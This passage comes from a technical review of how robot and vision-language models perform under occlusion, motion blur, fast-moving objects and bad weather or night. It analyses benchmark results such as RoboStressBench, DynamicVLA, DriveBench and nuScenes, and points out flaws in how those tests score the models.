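RoboStressBench covers occlusion along with other visual problems that a robot may meet. Wu and colleagues treat an image as the product of material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry, and divide these four factors into 16 categories. Of the 7,183 examples, 2,927 come from existing datasets and 1,660 from other real photographs. Wu and colleagues made the remaining 2,596 with image editors, for instance by adding clutter around an object, and annotators checked the results. About 61% of the examples require a model to mark a place or an object with a point or a box. The others are multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, the state of objects and what to do next.

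After the images were edited, accuracy on the same scenes and questions fell from 64.3% to 40.1% for the Qwen3.6 models, from 53.5% to 36.8% for Qwen3.5 and from 51.0% to 35.5% for Qwen3-VL. These figures combine all kinds of edit, so they do not show how much occlusion contributed to the losses.

InternVL3.5 fell from 10.0% to 9.9%, and Molmo2 from 12.2% to 11.5%. Both started so low that these small drops don't show robustness. The starting scores were low probably partly because a box counts only if its overlap with the correct box is at least 95% of the area the two cover together. If a box 100 pixels wide is off by three pixels to one side, the ratio is 97/103, or 94%, and the box fails. No InternVL3.5 or Molmo2 model passed this test more than 0.5% of the time.

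The main results cover 16 models. The table gives the scores of four of them on geometry, transparency, truncation and lighting.

| Category | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 58.3% | 58.7% | 69.1% | 46.9% |
| Truncation | 62.8% | 57.5% | 73.2% | 54.3% |
| Clutter | 33.1% | 31.1% | 45.8% | 24.3% |
| Stacked objects | 21.8% | 27.3% | 27.1% | 12.4% |
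| Objects that bend or fold | 26.9% | 28.8% | 38.0% | 8.6% |
| Transparency | 39.1% | 45.7% | 60.7% | 13.6% |
| Whole image too dark | 41.8% | 44.3% | 55.3% | 37.8% |
| Part of image too dark | 53.4% | 46.6% | 59.2% | 37.0% |
| Whole image too bright | 54.4% | 45.6% | 61.8% | 33.5% |
| Part of image too bright | 65.9% | 54.1% | 71.0% | 59.1% |
| All 16 categories | 46.2% | 44.8% | 58.1% | 32.9% |

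There are no matching scores for clear conditions, and the questions differ between categories, so these scores don't establish that stacking harms GPT-5.5 far more than occlusion does. All 16 models scored higher on occlusion than overall, which could mean that the occlusion questions were easier.

The strict box test may explain much of the gap. GPT-5.5 drew a box with at least 50% overlap in 80.3% of the box tasks, but reached 95% overlap in only 15.0%. InternVL3.5-8B, which almost never passes at 95%, scored 46.9% on occlusion and 12.4% on stacked objects, which suggests that the stacking category contains many more box tasks. Scoring probably doesn't explain all of the difficulty, because Wu and colleagues find that geometry problems tend to give the lowest scores within each type of localisation task. However, that comparison pools stacking with occlusion and clutter.

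The lighting scores need the same caution. Every model did worse when the whole image was too dark than when part of it was too bright. Glare leaves the rest of the image intact, so this is plausible, but differences in the questions could produce the same pattern. The limit of 64 output tokens may also have lowered the scores of models that normally reason at length, such as GPT-5.5. On O-Bench, letting three models think before they answered raised their scores by about five points.

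Wu and colleagues also tried correcting the images before the model answered. In their method, StressDART, Qwen3-VL-4B first identifies the main problem in an image. An image editor then applies a matching correction, such as brightening a dark picture, and Qwen3-VL-4B answers using both versions. Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 49.0% with both versions, and to 48.9% with the corrected image alone. The editing took about 150 GPU hours, three times as many as testing all the open models.

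The gain may be smaller on real images. The editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, is also one of the two editors that created the benchmark's synthetic problems, and it may be better at undoing its own edits than at correcting a real photograph. Occlusion is a more basic obstacle, because an editor that removes the box in front of the mug has to invent the hidden half. If it draws a handle where there is none, the robot may reach for it. Wu and colleagues report that editing made some right answers wrong by changing details that mattered.

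### Robot arms that cannot see the target

Li and colleagues placed an object between the fixed camera and something the robot needed in each of 2,000 simulated LIBERO scenes. They kept a scene only if the movements from the original demonstration still completed the task. In the set of tasks that vary the layout, three quarters of the scenes hid at least 60% of the target. The table gives success rates for models that used only the fixed camera.

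| Model | Original scenes | All occluded scenes | Object to move hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88.3% | 57.1% | 47.8% | 81.9% | 28.0% |
| OpenVLA | 92.7% | 40.7% | 28.9% | 67.5% | 13.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8% | 48.0% | 35.2% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| π0 | 89.3% | 49.3% | 40.8% | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 67.9% | 9.7% |

Hiding the object to be moved reduced performance more than hiding its destination. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a grasp needs a precise position, whereas a robot can drop something into a basket with less accuracy. The added object also makes the scene unfamiliar and can get in the arm's way, so missing visual information may not explain all of the loss. Placing the same object beside the target, without covering it, would separate these effects.

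Training can make a large difference even when the view stays the same. *Mind-VLA* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a real robot arm on three tasks with about a quarter of the target blocked. During training, the model had to predict how the whole target looks from three sides, using a 3D shape that software reconstructed from the demonstration videos. A control model had the same design and 50 demonstrations per task, but one of its training signals came from the visible scene instead of the complete object.

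Occlusion reduced the control's success rate from 57% to 28% and Mind-VLA's from 67% to 54%. With 90 occluded trials per model, the 26-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both robots had the same cameras, so the images contained enough evidence for at least 54% success, but the control failed to use it. Mind-VLA's training included information about the hidden side of the object, which ordinary captions and demonstrations leave out. Touching the obstacle also counted as a failure, so some of the remaining loss may be due to clumsy movement.

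Missing examples are a poor explanation for the third case, where the block is hidden from the wrist camera. In Zhai and colleagues' tests at 75 lux, the arm that used only images scored 100% on Pick-Place and Sorting but 60% on Stacking. Most failures came after the grasp, when the held cube blocked the camera's view of the cube below. Picking up the cube earned half the credit, so if the arm did that in all ten trials, a score of 60% means it completed only two stacks.

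The 170 stacking demonstrations came from the same wrist camera, so presumably they all contained this occlusion. Adding event data left the score at 60%, as one would expect when the same obstacle blocks the sensor. Stacking also demands more precision than the other tasks and had the fewest demonstrations, so the blocked view may not explain the whole shortfall. Zhai and colleagues propose moving the camera, fitting mirrors near the gripper or adding an external camera.

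### What another view, memory or prediction could add

A second camera provides information that the first one lacks. Adding the wrist camera's view raised success by 2 to 8 percentage points in the original LIBERO scenes, depending on the model, and by 22 to 46 points in the occluded scenes.

Li and colleagues also trained a version of UniVLA to generate the wrist camera's view from the fixed camera's image and then act on both. It succeeded in 65.1% of the occluded tasks, compared with 57.1% for UniVLA itself and 74.0% when the new model received the real wrist view. The model computes the generated view from the same image and instruction, so that view cannot contain new evidence about the scene, and the gain of eight points must come from what the model learned in training. The real view does contain new evidence, and it added a further nine points. It is unclear whether the new model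 had an advantage in its training data, because Li and colleagues state that all methods learned from the same demonstrations but also describe the first stage of training as starting from an occluded view.

*UniviewVLA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from a model that predicts how a scene will look from several viewpoints. With two ordinary cameras as input, its success rate on tasks designed around occlusion rose from 40.0% to 73.3%.

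Memory helps when the object was visible earlier. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about 3.6 seconds to pass behind a five-metre van, so a model that retains only two seconds of video loses track of them before they reappear. This calls for a longer memory rather than more pictures of vans, but the model would still have to learn from video that people continue to exist behind vehicles.

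Video generators often make objects vanish behind obstacles or reappear in impossible places. To help correct this, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, wrote 150 programs that animate objects passing behind screens, moving inside containers or hitting barriers, and used them to produce 1.5 million training clips. People compared how 14 models continued or recreated such scenes. The model trained on the clips ranked first among the four that continue a video directly, and third overall.

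The result suggests that data can teach a model to track hidden objects. However, the competing models differ in many other ways, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the clips. The 300 test scenes also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, which favours the model trained on those clips. A model that does well on these scenes may not do as well on a busy street.

If the pedestrian was behind the van before the car arrived, memory can't help, because the car's cameras never recorded them. A camera elsewhere on the street could reveal them. Otherwise the car has to act on the chance that somebody is there. More data could help with this, because a model can learn that caution from recordings of drivers who slow down beside parked vans, even though no pedestrian is visible when they slow down.

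## Fast motion

A moving object blurs during the exposure, changes position abruptly between frames, and keeps moving while the robot computes its next actions. The training data have a gap for each of these problems, but more data do not solve all of them. When objects in a simulator moved at up to 10 centimetres per second, one VLA's success rate fell from 44.8% to 7.5%, and training it on moving objects added only two percentage points. Another model's success rate doubled without new training after researchers changed the timing of its actions.

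### Blur within a frame

Suppose an object moves sideways at speed v, at a distance Z from a camera whose focal length is f pixels. During an exposure of length t, it smears over

b = f · v · t / Z

pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, an object half a metre away that moves at 1 metre per second crosses 1,200 pixels a second, so a 10-millisecond exposure smears it over 12 pixels. At five metres, the smear is only 1.2 pixels. Blur is therefore worst for close objects, such as those a robot arm handles. A camera on the arm's wrist adds blur of its own. If this camera turns at one radian (57 degrees) per second, everything in view smears over 6 pixels in 10 milliseconds, however far away it is.

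Motion blur averages the light along an object's path. A 12-pixel smear turns stripes that repeat every 12 pixels into uniform grey, and no training can recover them from that image. A smooth pattern that repeats every 24 pixels keeps about 64% of its contrast, so a model could learn to recognise it. Blur may therefore erase the print on a bottle but leave the bottle's outline visible.

At 1/60 of a second, a common exposure time in web photographs, the object in the example smears over 20 pixels. People probably delete many such pictures rather than publish them. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes motion blur as largely absent from curated training data but gives no count.

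Zhai and colleagues tested blur on the SO100 arm from the low-light experiments. They measured blur by exposure time, which ranged from 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, compared with 10 milliseconds in the other tests. The success rates below are for the model that used only images.

| Exposure | Pick-Place | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 100% | 77.5% |
| 200 ms | 85% | 75% |
| 300 ms | 40% | 52.5% |
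| 400 ms | 30% | 32.5% |
| 500 ms | 15% | 20% |
| 1,000 ms | 0% | 5% |

The team changed the lighting and the exposure together, so blur may not explain the whole decline. A long exposure also makes the image out of date. At 1,000 milliseconds, the image averages everything the camera saw over one second, about a tenth of the length of a Pick-Place demonstration. The objects lay still, so the blur came from the arm's movement. A robot that stopped for one exposure before taking each image could have avoided most of the blur.

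None of these models had trained on motion-blurred images. A separate version was trained on software-blurred images, but the team tested it only in dim light. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar blur from the effect of lost information. With an event camera's signals added, the arm still scored 85% on Pick-Place at 400 milliseconds, so the task remained possible with another sensor.

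### Change between frames

At 30 frames a second, the object in the example moves 40 pixels between frames. At one frame a second, it moves 1,200 pixels, nearly twice the width of a 640-pixel image, so it may appear in one frame or in none. Tests of video models often use this lower rate to save computation.

A single sharp image does not show whether an object is moving, and a blurred one may show the line along which it moves but not the direction. Image-text pairs, the largest part of the training data, therefore teach a model very little about motion. Video could fill the gap, but only if a model must use the motion to do well in training. Two studies cast doubt on whether models must do so. *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022) reports that models trained on single frames did surprisingly well on popular video-language datasets, even against models designed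 to follow events over time. *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by picking one frame from each video and giving it to an image model.

Newer tests have the same problem. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 video benchmarks. On the 51 with the relevant checks, models given the frames in random order kept a median 96% of their full-video accuracy. With a single frame, accuracy came within five points of the full-video result on only 8 of 78 benchmarks. So most questions require several views of a scene but hardly depend on the order of events. In *VideoZeroBench* (2026), a test with questions about small objects and brief actions, 216 of the 500 questions need only one frame.

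Training data has weaknesses similar to those of benchmarks. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines Video-R1-260K, a dataset widely used for the final stage of training video models. About 56% of its questions concern still images. GPT-5-mini answered 30.9% of all the questions correctly from the text alone. If most of them have four options, guessing would give 25%, so the text may reveal far fewer answers than that figure suggests. Still, a model trained only on the 69.1% of questions that GPT-5-mini had not answered correctly scored up to 6.2 points higher than one trained on the full set. Answering those questions requires seeing the images or video, but not necessarily motion.

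*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions they can't reliably answer without using motion. Each of its 600 items has two videos with the same objects and background, such as a person shaking a cup and the same person holding it still. Each item also has two questions, and the right answer to each question differs between the videos. A model that relies only on the objects gives the same answer for both videos and gets one wrong. An item counts as correct only if all four answers are right, which guessing achieves 6.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, got 48.2% of the items right, and people got 98.2%.

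Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.5% on recognising single events but 37.3% on judging how an event unfolds, for example how fast or how forcefully. GPT-5 scored 58.3% and 32.4% on the same tasks. More frames or longer reasoning helped little, and GPT-5 gained only 3.3 points. Both models are now several versions old.

Newer models do much better on a different test. *VideoACE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 four-option questions about fast actions in 100 clips of sports, fights, dance and similar scenes. Half of the questions depend on evidence that lasts 0.9 seconds or less. Sampling one frame per second captures at most one frame of an interval that short, and misses a 0.9-second interval entirely one time in ten. Gemini 4 Argon still answered 80.8% of the questions correctly at this rate, though it had also generated them, which may have favoured it.

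When the models could request up to 24 frames per second for parts of a clip, Gemini 4 Argon's score rose to 88.1% and Gemini 3.6 Flash's rose from 65.6% to 79.8%. On questions about how often an action repeats, Gemini 3.6 Flash's score rose from 36.9% to 75.0%. The models had no new training, so the original sampling must have left out evidence that they could already use. A little of the gain may come from giving the models a second chance to answer.

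Extra frames do not help every model. Qwen3.7-Flash gained only three points on VideoACE. In *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026), the model's accuracy on action and motion questions in Video-MME-v2, a more general test, fell from 34.4% to 31.9% when it could inspect the video further. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 55.0% to 59.2% on the same questions.

Training can also help, particularly if it targets motion. *COMET* (2026) reports that ordinary training on video questions improved several open models by 2.4 to 4.2 points. A method that makes changes over time explicit and rewards the model for using them brought the total gain to between 5.9 and 10.2 points. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model to separate actions from their surroundings raised its score on MotionBench, a test of fine-grained movement, from 54.8% to 57.8%. That is close to the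 58.8% scored by gpt-5-chat, a much stronger model in general. Both methods change how the model learns as well as what it learns from, so their gains do not measure the effect of missing data alone.

Video-language models can misjudge even a car's direction of travel. *Mind the Temporal Gap* (2026) describes a test of six models on simulated clips of a car, with 200 clips for each type of motion. The models had to choose between two answers, such as forward and backward. They failed with ordinary prompts, although their internal signals contained enough information to tell the motions apart. For these clips, the main obstacle was turning that information into the right answer, rather than the frame rate or the vision network. More questions about motion in training might correct this.

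### A world that moves while the robot computes

In Zhai and colleagues' tests, the SO100 arm computed 40 actions at a time and carried out 30 per second, so it acted for 1.33 seconds before it used a new image. An object moving at 0.2 metres per second travels 27 centimetres in that time, far enough for the gripper to miss it. Computing the actions also takes time, and if it takes a quarter of a second, a car moving at 25 metres per second travels more than six metres before it finishes.

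Small errors in a robot's actions can make it fail. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added random noise to the actions of π0 in simulated tasks with stationary objects. Noise of 2.5% of the allowed range reduced π0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% reduced it to zero. The same relative amount of noise in the images did much less harm. An action computed for a moving object's earlier position is also wrong, and the error can be large if the object moves fast.

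Most robot datasets contain only stationary objects, according to *Towards Generalizable Robotic Manipulation in Dynamic Environments* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Recording more demonstrations by remote control would not make up for the lack of moving objects, because operators struggle to react in time when an object moves unpredictably.

Fang and colleagues used a simulator instead. Their software first carries out a task with a stationary object and records how long the robot takes. It then calculates where a moving object must start to reach the same place at the right moment, and replays the robot's movements. The resulting dataset, DOMINO, has over 110,000 demonstrations of 35 tasks.

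In the main tests, objects moved in straight lines at constant speeds of up to 0.1 metres per second. π0.5 succeeded in 44.8% of trials with stationary objects but only 7.5% with moving ones, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 17.5% to 6.7%. Adding moving objects to the training data raised π0.5 to only 9.6% and OpenVLA-OFT to 9.1%, so most of the loss remained.

Fang and colleagues blame the models' design, because most VLAs receive only the current image. Suppose a block is at the same spot in two scenes, moving left in one and right in the other. The images are identical, but the robot has to reach in different directions. More demonstrations cannot resolve this because the model's input leaves out the motion, even though the camera recorded it.

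That explanation is incomplete. Giving OpenVLA-OFT the object's true future path raised its success rate only from 9.1% to 10.3%. The model followed the object more closely but moved jerkily when it tried to handle it. The demonstrations in DOMINO may be partly responsible. They cover moving objects well but include few reactions to them, because in each one the robot replays a plan that is certain to meet the object and never corrects a near miss.

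Fang and colleagues' model, PUMA, receives a map of how each part of the scene has moved in recent frames. During training, it also has to predict how the target object will look next. The motion map alone raised success from 10.9% to 11.7%, and prediction raised it to 17.2%. PUMA takes 104 milliseconds to compute its actions and π0.5 takes 103, so faster computing does not explain PUMA's advantage. Adding demonstrations with stationary objects to the training data raised the success rate of an earlier version of PUMA with moving objects from 14.8% to 19.7%, so the models evidently also lacked some ordinary skill at the tasks.

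In five tasks on a real two-armed robot, PUMA succeeded in 42% of 100 trials and π0.5 in 24%. Both learned from the same 50 real demonstrations per task. But PUMA had already trained on the simulated moving objects and π0.5 apparently had not, so the difference reflects both the models' design and their training data.

### More data or better timing

In *DynamicVLA*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) separate these influences more clearly. They built a simulated test with objects moving at up to 1 metre per second and generated 200,000 demonstrations with software. In these demonstrations, the robot keeps updating its target as the object moves, unlike in DOMINO's replayed plans. None of the nine existing models trained on this data succeeded in more than 13.6% of its 1,800 trials. DynamicVLA, a small model with 0.4 billion parameters, succeeded in 47.1%.

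DynamicVLA plans 20 actions at a time, covering 0.8 seconds, and takes 0.226 seconds to compute them. A conventional robot would finish all 20, wait for the next plan, and then start with an action meant for 0.226 seconds earlier. In that time, an object moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 11 centimetres. DynamicVLA avoids the wait by computing the next plan while the arm is still moving. It also skips roughly the first six actions of each new plan, because their intended times have already passed. Xie and colleagues tested the two changes separately.

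| Timing | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conventional | 30.3% |
| Skips outdated actions | 36.1% |
| Computes while moving | 39.7% |
| Both | 47.1% |

They then applied both changes to two existing models. SmolVLA's success rate doubled from 12.7% to 25.6%, while that of π0.5, which takes longer to compute, rose from 11.1% to 15.9%. They didn't retrain either model, so better timing must account for these gains.

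Timing explains only part of the difference between the models. Even with conventional timing, DynamicVLA did more than twice as well as any existing model. This may be partly because it receives two images taken 80 milliseconds apart. With only the current image, its success rate dropped to 38.2%, although the computing time hardly changed. It also trained for about two weeks on 32 processors, while the other models were trained with their developers' standard recipes, so the amount of training may have differed.

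Faster planning is not always better either. A version of DynamicVLA with half as many layers in its language model needed only 0.127 seconds per plan but scored 44.2%, while a larger version needed 0.317 seconds and scored 48.4%. Adding up to 0.16 seconds of delay to the standard version left its success rate at exactly 47.06%. The number of successes in 1,800 trials did not change by even one, which is surprising, so this result needs repeating. If it holds, a robot can tolerate some delay as long as each plan lasts until the next one is ready and the model can predict where the object will be. The model has to learn to make such predictions by training on moving objects, so good timing is of little use without that data.

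DynamicVLA could often handle objects moving faster than any in its training data. Xie and colleagues trained it on objects moving at up to 0.75 metres per second and tested it at 0.75 to 1 metre per second, with unfamiliar friction as well. It succeeded in 65% of these trials, compared with 60.5% in a test of reactions at familiar speeds. The scenes and tasks differed, so the higher success rate does not show that faster objects were easier, but there is no sign of a large loss at unfamiliar speeds.

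Unexpected pushes and collisions, which the researchers introduced only during testing, reduced success to 26.5%. Success was 33.5% on instructions that identify an object by its motion, even though the training demonstrations included instructions about speed. In trials on real robots, a second arm launched objects at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 metres per second. DynamicVLA again did better than the existing models but had trouble with requests such as placing the slower of two balls in a bowl.

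## When test scores mislead

Most of the evidence for premise 2, that models do worse in difficult conditions, comes from comparing two scores. The difference can hide a real loss or suggest one that isn't there. One driving model answered over 90% of a set of questions correctly with no visual input, so fog could hardly have lowered its score. A lidar detector lost nearly half its score at night, although lidar supplies its own light and doesn't need daylight. Better-controlled tests still support the premise. On real images that differ only in the weather, three models lost about 7 to 9 points.

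### Right answers without looking

Suppose a test asks how 1,000 cars are moving, and 900 of them are going straight ahead. A model that always answers "going ahead" scores 90% in clear weather, in fog and with the camera switched off, so it shows no degradation. A second model uses the picture. In clear weather it is right about 860 of the 900 cars going ahead and 90 of the 100 turning cars, for a score of 95%. If fog reduces these numbers to 820 and 40, its score falls to 86%. It now ranks below the first model, although it still recognises 40 turning cars and the first model recognises none.

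Balanced accuracy corrects for this. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. With "ahead" and "turning" as the two classes, the blind model scores 50% in any weather, while the second model falls from 93% to 66%. The paper also uses label flip probability, which is how often a model's answer changes when software degrades the image. This measure is easy to apply because it needs no correct answers, but a model that ignores the image never changes its answer and so gets a perfect result.

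Real driving tests have the same weakness. DriveLM is a widely used set of questions about scenes from nuScenes, and most of the vehicles it asks about are going ahead. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong et al., 2025) tested DriveLM-Agent, a model trained on these questions. The model answered 95.6% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly with images, and 90.7% when its visual features were set to zero so that no information from the image reached the language model. Random guessing scored 27.6%.

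With black images, the same model scored only 64.9%. Black images are an imperfect substitute for removing the image because they still produce features, and unusual ones, which may have disrupted the model's usual way of answering. On questions about what the recording car will do, whose answers combine steering and speed, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 35.9% without visual features, so the images mattered more there.

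Xie and colleagues built DriveBench, a benchmark with a better balance of answers, from 200 moments in DriveLM. Software degrades the images in 15 ways, including darkness, fog, rain, snow, splashes on the lens, camera failure, motion blur and transmission errors. The team tested 12 VLMs on clean images, degraded images and black images, which left the models only the question text. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the models on multiple-choice questions.

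| Model | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |

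On perception, four of the seven models did about as well without a picture as with one. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" every time, so its 50% is the share of cars going ahead. Other models could take hints from the question, which states the camera and the object's position in the image. Without pictures, Qwen2-VL-7B's answers varied with that position. People who answered a sample of the questions did much worse on degraded images. Most models' scores hardly changed, evidently because the models did not use the information that people lost when the images were degraded.

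The remaining three models lost 20 to 37 points, but failure to see the scene may not be the only reason. The options are going ahead, turning left and turning right, so guessing would score about a third, well above Phi-3's 17.5%. Phi-3 probably declined to answer many questions, which the scoring counts as errors. Mentioning the degradation in the question had a similar effect. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points on average, and some models replied that they could not determine the answer from the image. A model that gives such replies can therefore show a larger drop than one that guesses. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may rely less on habitual answers.

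### Better scores at night than by day

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open VLMs on yes-or-no questions such as "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" The 108 real images for the weather questions come from BDD100K and include 17 night scenes and 24 clear daytime scenes. All six models did better on the night scenes than on the clear daytime scenes.

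| Model | Clear day | Night | All scenes, right answer "yes" | All scenes, right answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 36.6% | 80.2% | 76.0% | 46.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 67.6% | 75.5% | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 69.4% | 79.6% | 43.8% | 85.8% |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| InternVL3 8B | 82.5% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 78.3% | 91.1% | 72.8% | 79.0% |

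Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that "yes" is the right answer to many of these questions at night, and that the models exploit this. Moondream fits this explanation well because it tends to answer "yes" and did badly on clear scenes, where a driver seldom needs headlights or a lower speed.

SmolVLM scored 79.6% even though it leans strongly towards "no", which should have lowered its score if "yes" was usually right at night. A general bias towards one answer therefore can't explain the whole pattern. The models may have a default answer for each question, or night may be easy to recognise and enough on its own to determine the right answer. Counting how often "yes" is correct for each question at night would help to separate these explanations. Either way, the scores are weak evidence of how well the models see in the dark, because recognising night takes far less detail than finding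 a pedestrian.

Asking each question again in negated form is a useful control, because a model that gives the same answer to both versions must get one wrong. Five of the six models scored between 37% and 52% on the negated questions, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 73%. Some of these errors may come from trouble with the word "not" rather than from ignoring the picture.

Gangisetty and colleagues also used software to add fog, rain and snow to the clear scenes. On average, the models' answers differed between the clear and altered versions in 29% of pairs, which the paper treats as too low. But whether an answer should change depends on the question. Fog should change the answer to a question about headlights, but not to one about whether the junction has a traffic light. PaliGemma changed its answers most often, in 39% of pairs, yet it was less accurate overall than the three largest models. Scoring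 each change as right or wrong would be more informative than counting changes.

### Night scenes with different objects

In their 2024 survey of driving datasets, Liu and colleagues ran three 3D object detectors on nuScenes. The table gives mean average precision.

| Detector | Sensors | Whole validation set | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNeXt | Lidar | 60.5 | 32.4 | 58.7 |
| UVTR | Lidar | 60.8 | 33.9 | 56.5 |
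| TransFusion | Lidar and cameras | 68.9 | 37.5 | 65.8 |

Something other than darkness must differ between the night scenes and the rest. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in scores at night to low light, but lidar measures distances with its own laser pulses, and the two lidar-only detectors lost 46% and 44% of their scores, about as much as the detector that also uses cameras.

The mix of objects may explain lower scores at night. Mean average precision gives equal weight to each of ten object classes, however few objects a class has, and only 15 of the 150 validation scenes show night. *See through the Dark* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives no night scores for buses, trailers or construction vehicles, presumably because the night scenes contain none. If the scoring software records zero for a class without objects, the mean falls even when the detector works as well at night as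 it does by day.

The class-by-class results in *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, allow a rough estimate of how much missing classes lower the night score. PointPillars, a lidar detector, had an average precision of 28.2 for buses, 23.4 for trailers and 4.1 for construction vehicles, and a mean of 30.5 over all ten classes. Setting these three classes to zero reduces the mean to 24.9, a loss of 18%. PointPillars' actual loss at night was 36%, so missing classes could explain about half of it. Leaving the three classes out of the average would instead raise the mean to 35.6, so the score can fall or rise depending only on how empty classes are treated.

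Labelling may explain some of the remaining loss. The nuScenes paper notes that night scenes have very few objects and that objects with poor visibility are harder to annotate. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in the dark and the lidar detects them, the correct detection counts as a false alarm.

Cameras did lose more than lidar at night. In the *nuScenes* tests, two camera-only detectors kept 45% and 42% of their scores, while the lidar detector PointPillars kept 64%. If PointPillars' loss reflects everything about the night scenes except the darkness, dividing the camera figures by 0.64 removes those other effects and gives 70% and 66%. Darkness itself would then have lowered the camera scores by about a third, rather than by more than half. This correction is crude because the missing classes do not affect every detector equally, but the result is probably closer to the effect of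 darkness than the raw figures are.

The small losses in rain may mislead in the opposite direction. nuScenes labels a scene as rainy if there are drops on the windscreen, even when no rain is falling. One of the camera-only detectors did 3% better on these scenes than on the whole set. Neither set of rain scores gives much evidence of how detectors perform in a downpour.

The mix of objects can change between two recordings of the same road. For *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded a motorway work zone by day and by night, about a week apart. Barriers made up 26% of the labelled boxes by day and 62% at night, while cars fell from 33% to 14%. The night recordings had no buses or motorcycles and only two pedestrians, so the team left these classes out of the night scores. The day and night averages therefore cover different sets of object classes.

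### Real weather and software weather

The best way to remove such differences is to compare images of the same scene in clear and bad weather. Gella and colleagues assembled such pairs for WeatherProof in 2023, using real rain, fog and snow. They tested models that assign every pixel to a class, such as road or building, and scored how well the predicted regions overlapped the correct ones, out of 100. After training on both kinds of image, InternImage scored 53.2 in clear weather and 45.2 in bad weather. ConvNeXt scored 49.9 and 40.9, and Swin scored 50.3 and 43.7.

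These losses of 7 to 9 points are good evidence for premise 2, though the models are not VLMs. The loss also depends on the training images. When Gella and colleagues trained Swin only on bad-weather images, it did slightly better in bad weather (33.2) than in clear weather (31.6).

Inexact pairs are less useful. ACDC also pairs each bad-weather image with a clear reference image, but Gella and colleagues found large differences between the paired scenes. They measured how strongly different images would change the weights of a trained InternImage model. A new scene in clear weather had an average effect of 58, compared with 40 for a familiar scene in bad weather. Differences between scenes can therefore matter more than the weather a test is meant to measure.

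Exact real pairs are hard to collect, so most researchers add weather to images with software. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested how well scores on such images predict scores in real weather. They compared the scores of models trained on Cityscapes on degraded Cityscapes images with the same models' scores on ACDC. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't predict the other at all.

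| Software corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 types | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Scores in synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog (a correlation of 0.349). For fog, one of the conditions that matter most, this contradicts the conclusion Agnihotri and colleagues draw from the average, that software corruption is a reliable substitute for collecting real images. Synthetic frost predicted the results in real fog better than synthetic fog did, which suggests that some of the correlations reflect how strong the models are in general rather than any likeness between the conditions. The result for night is less informative because the "brightness" corruption makes images lighter, so it does not show whether careful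 darkening would predict performance at night.

Correlation also ignores the size of the loss. If every model lost 5 points in synthetic fog and 25 in real fog, the correlation would be perfect, but a developer who relied on the synthetic test would expect a fifth of the real loss.

The way software adds fog may explain part of the mismatch. DriveBench blends cloud-like noise over the whole image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. More realistic methods exist. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used a jury of VLMs to judge whether images convincingly showed a condition. The jury accepted 93.3% of both real rain images and images with rain added by a Qwen model. For snow, it accepted 91.7% of real images and 92.5% of those from the best generators. However, an image that a VLM classifies as realistic does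 not necessarily cause the same errors as real weather.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a test of models that count people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow until certain image statistics fall within the range its developers measured in real photographs. The paper notes that this checks how the images look, not whether models would rank in the same order in real weather.

### Low starting scores and severity scales

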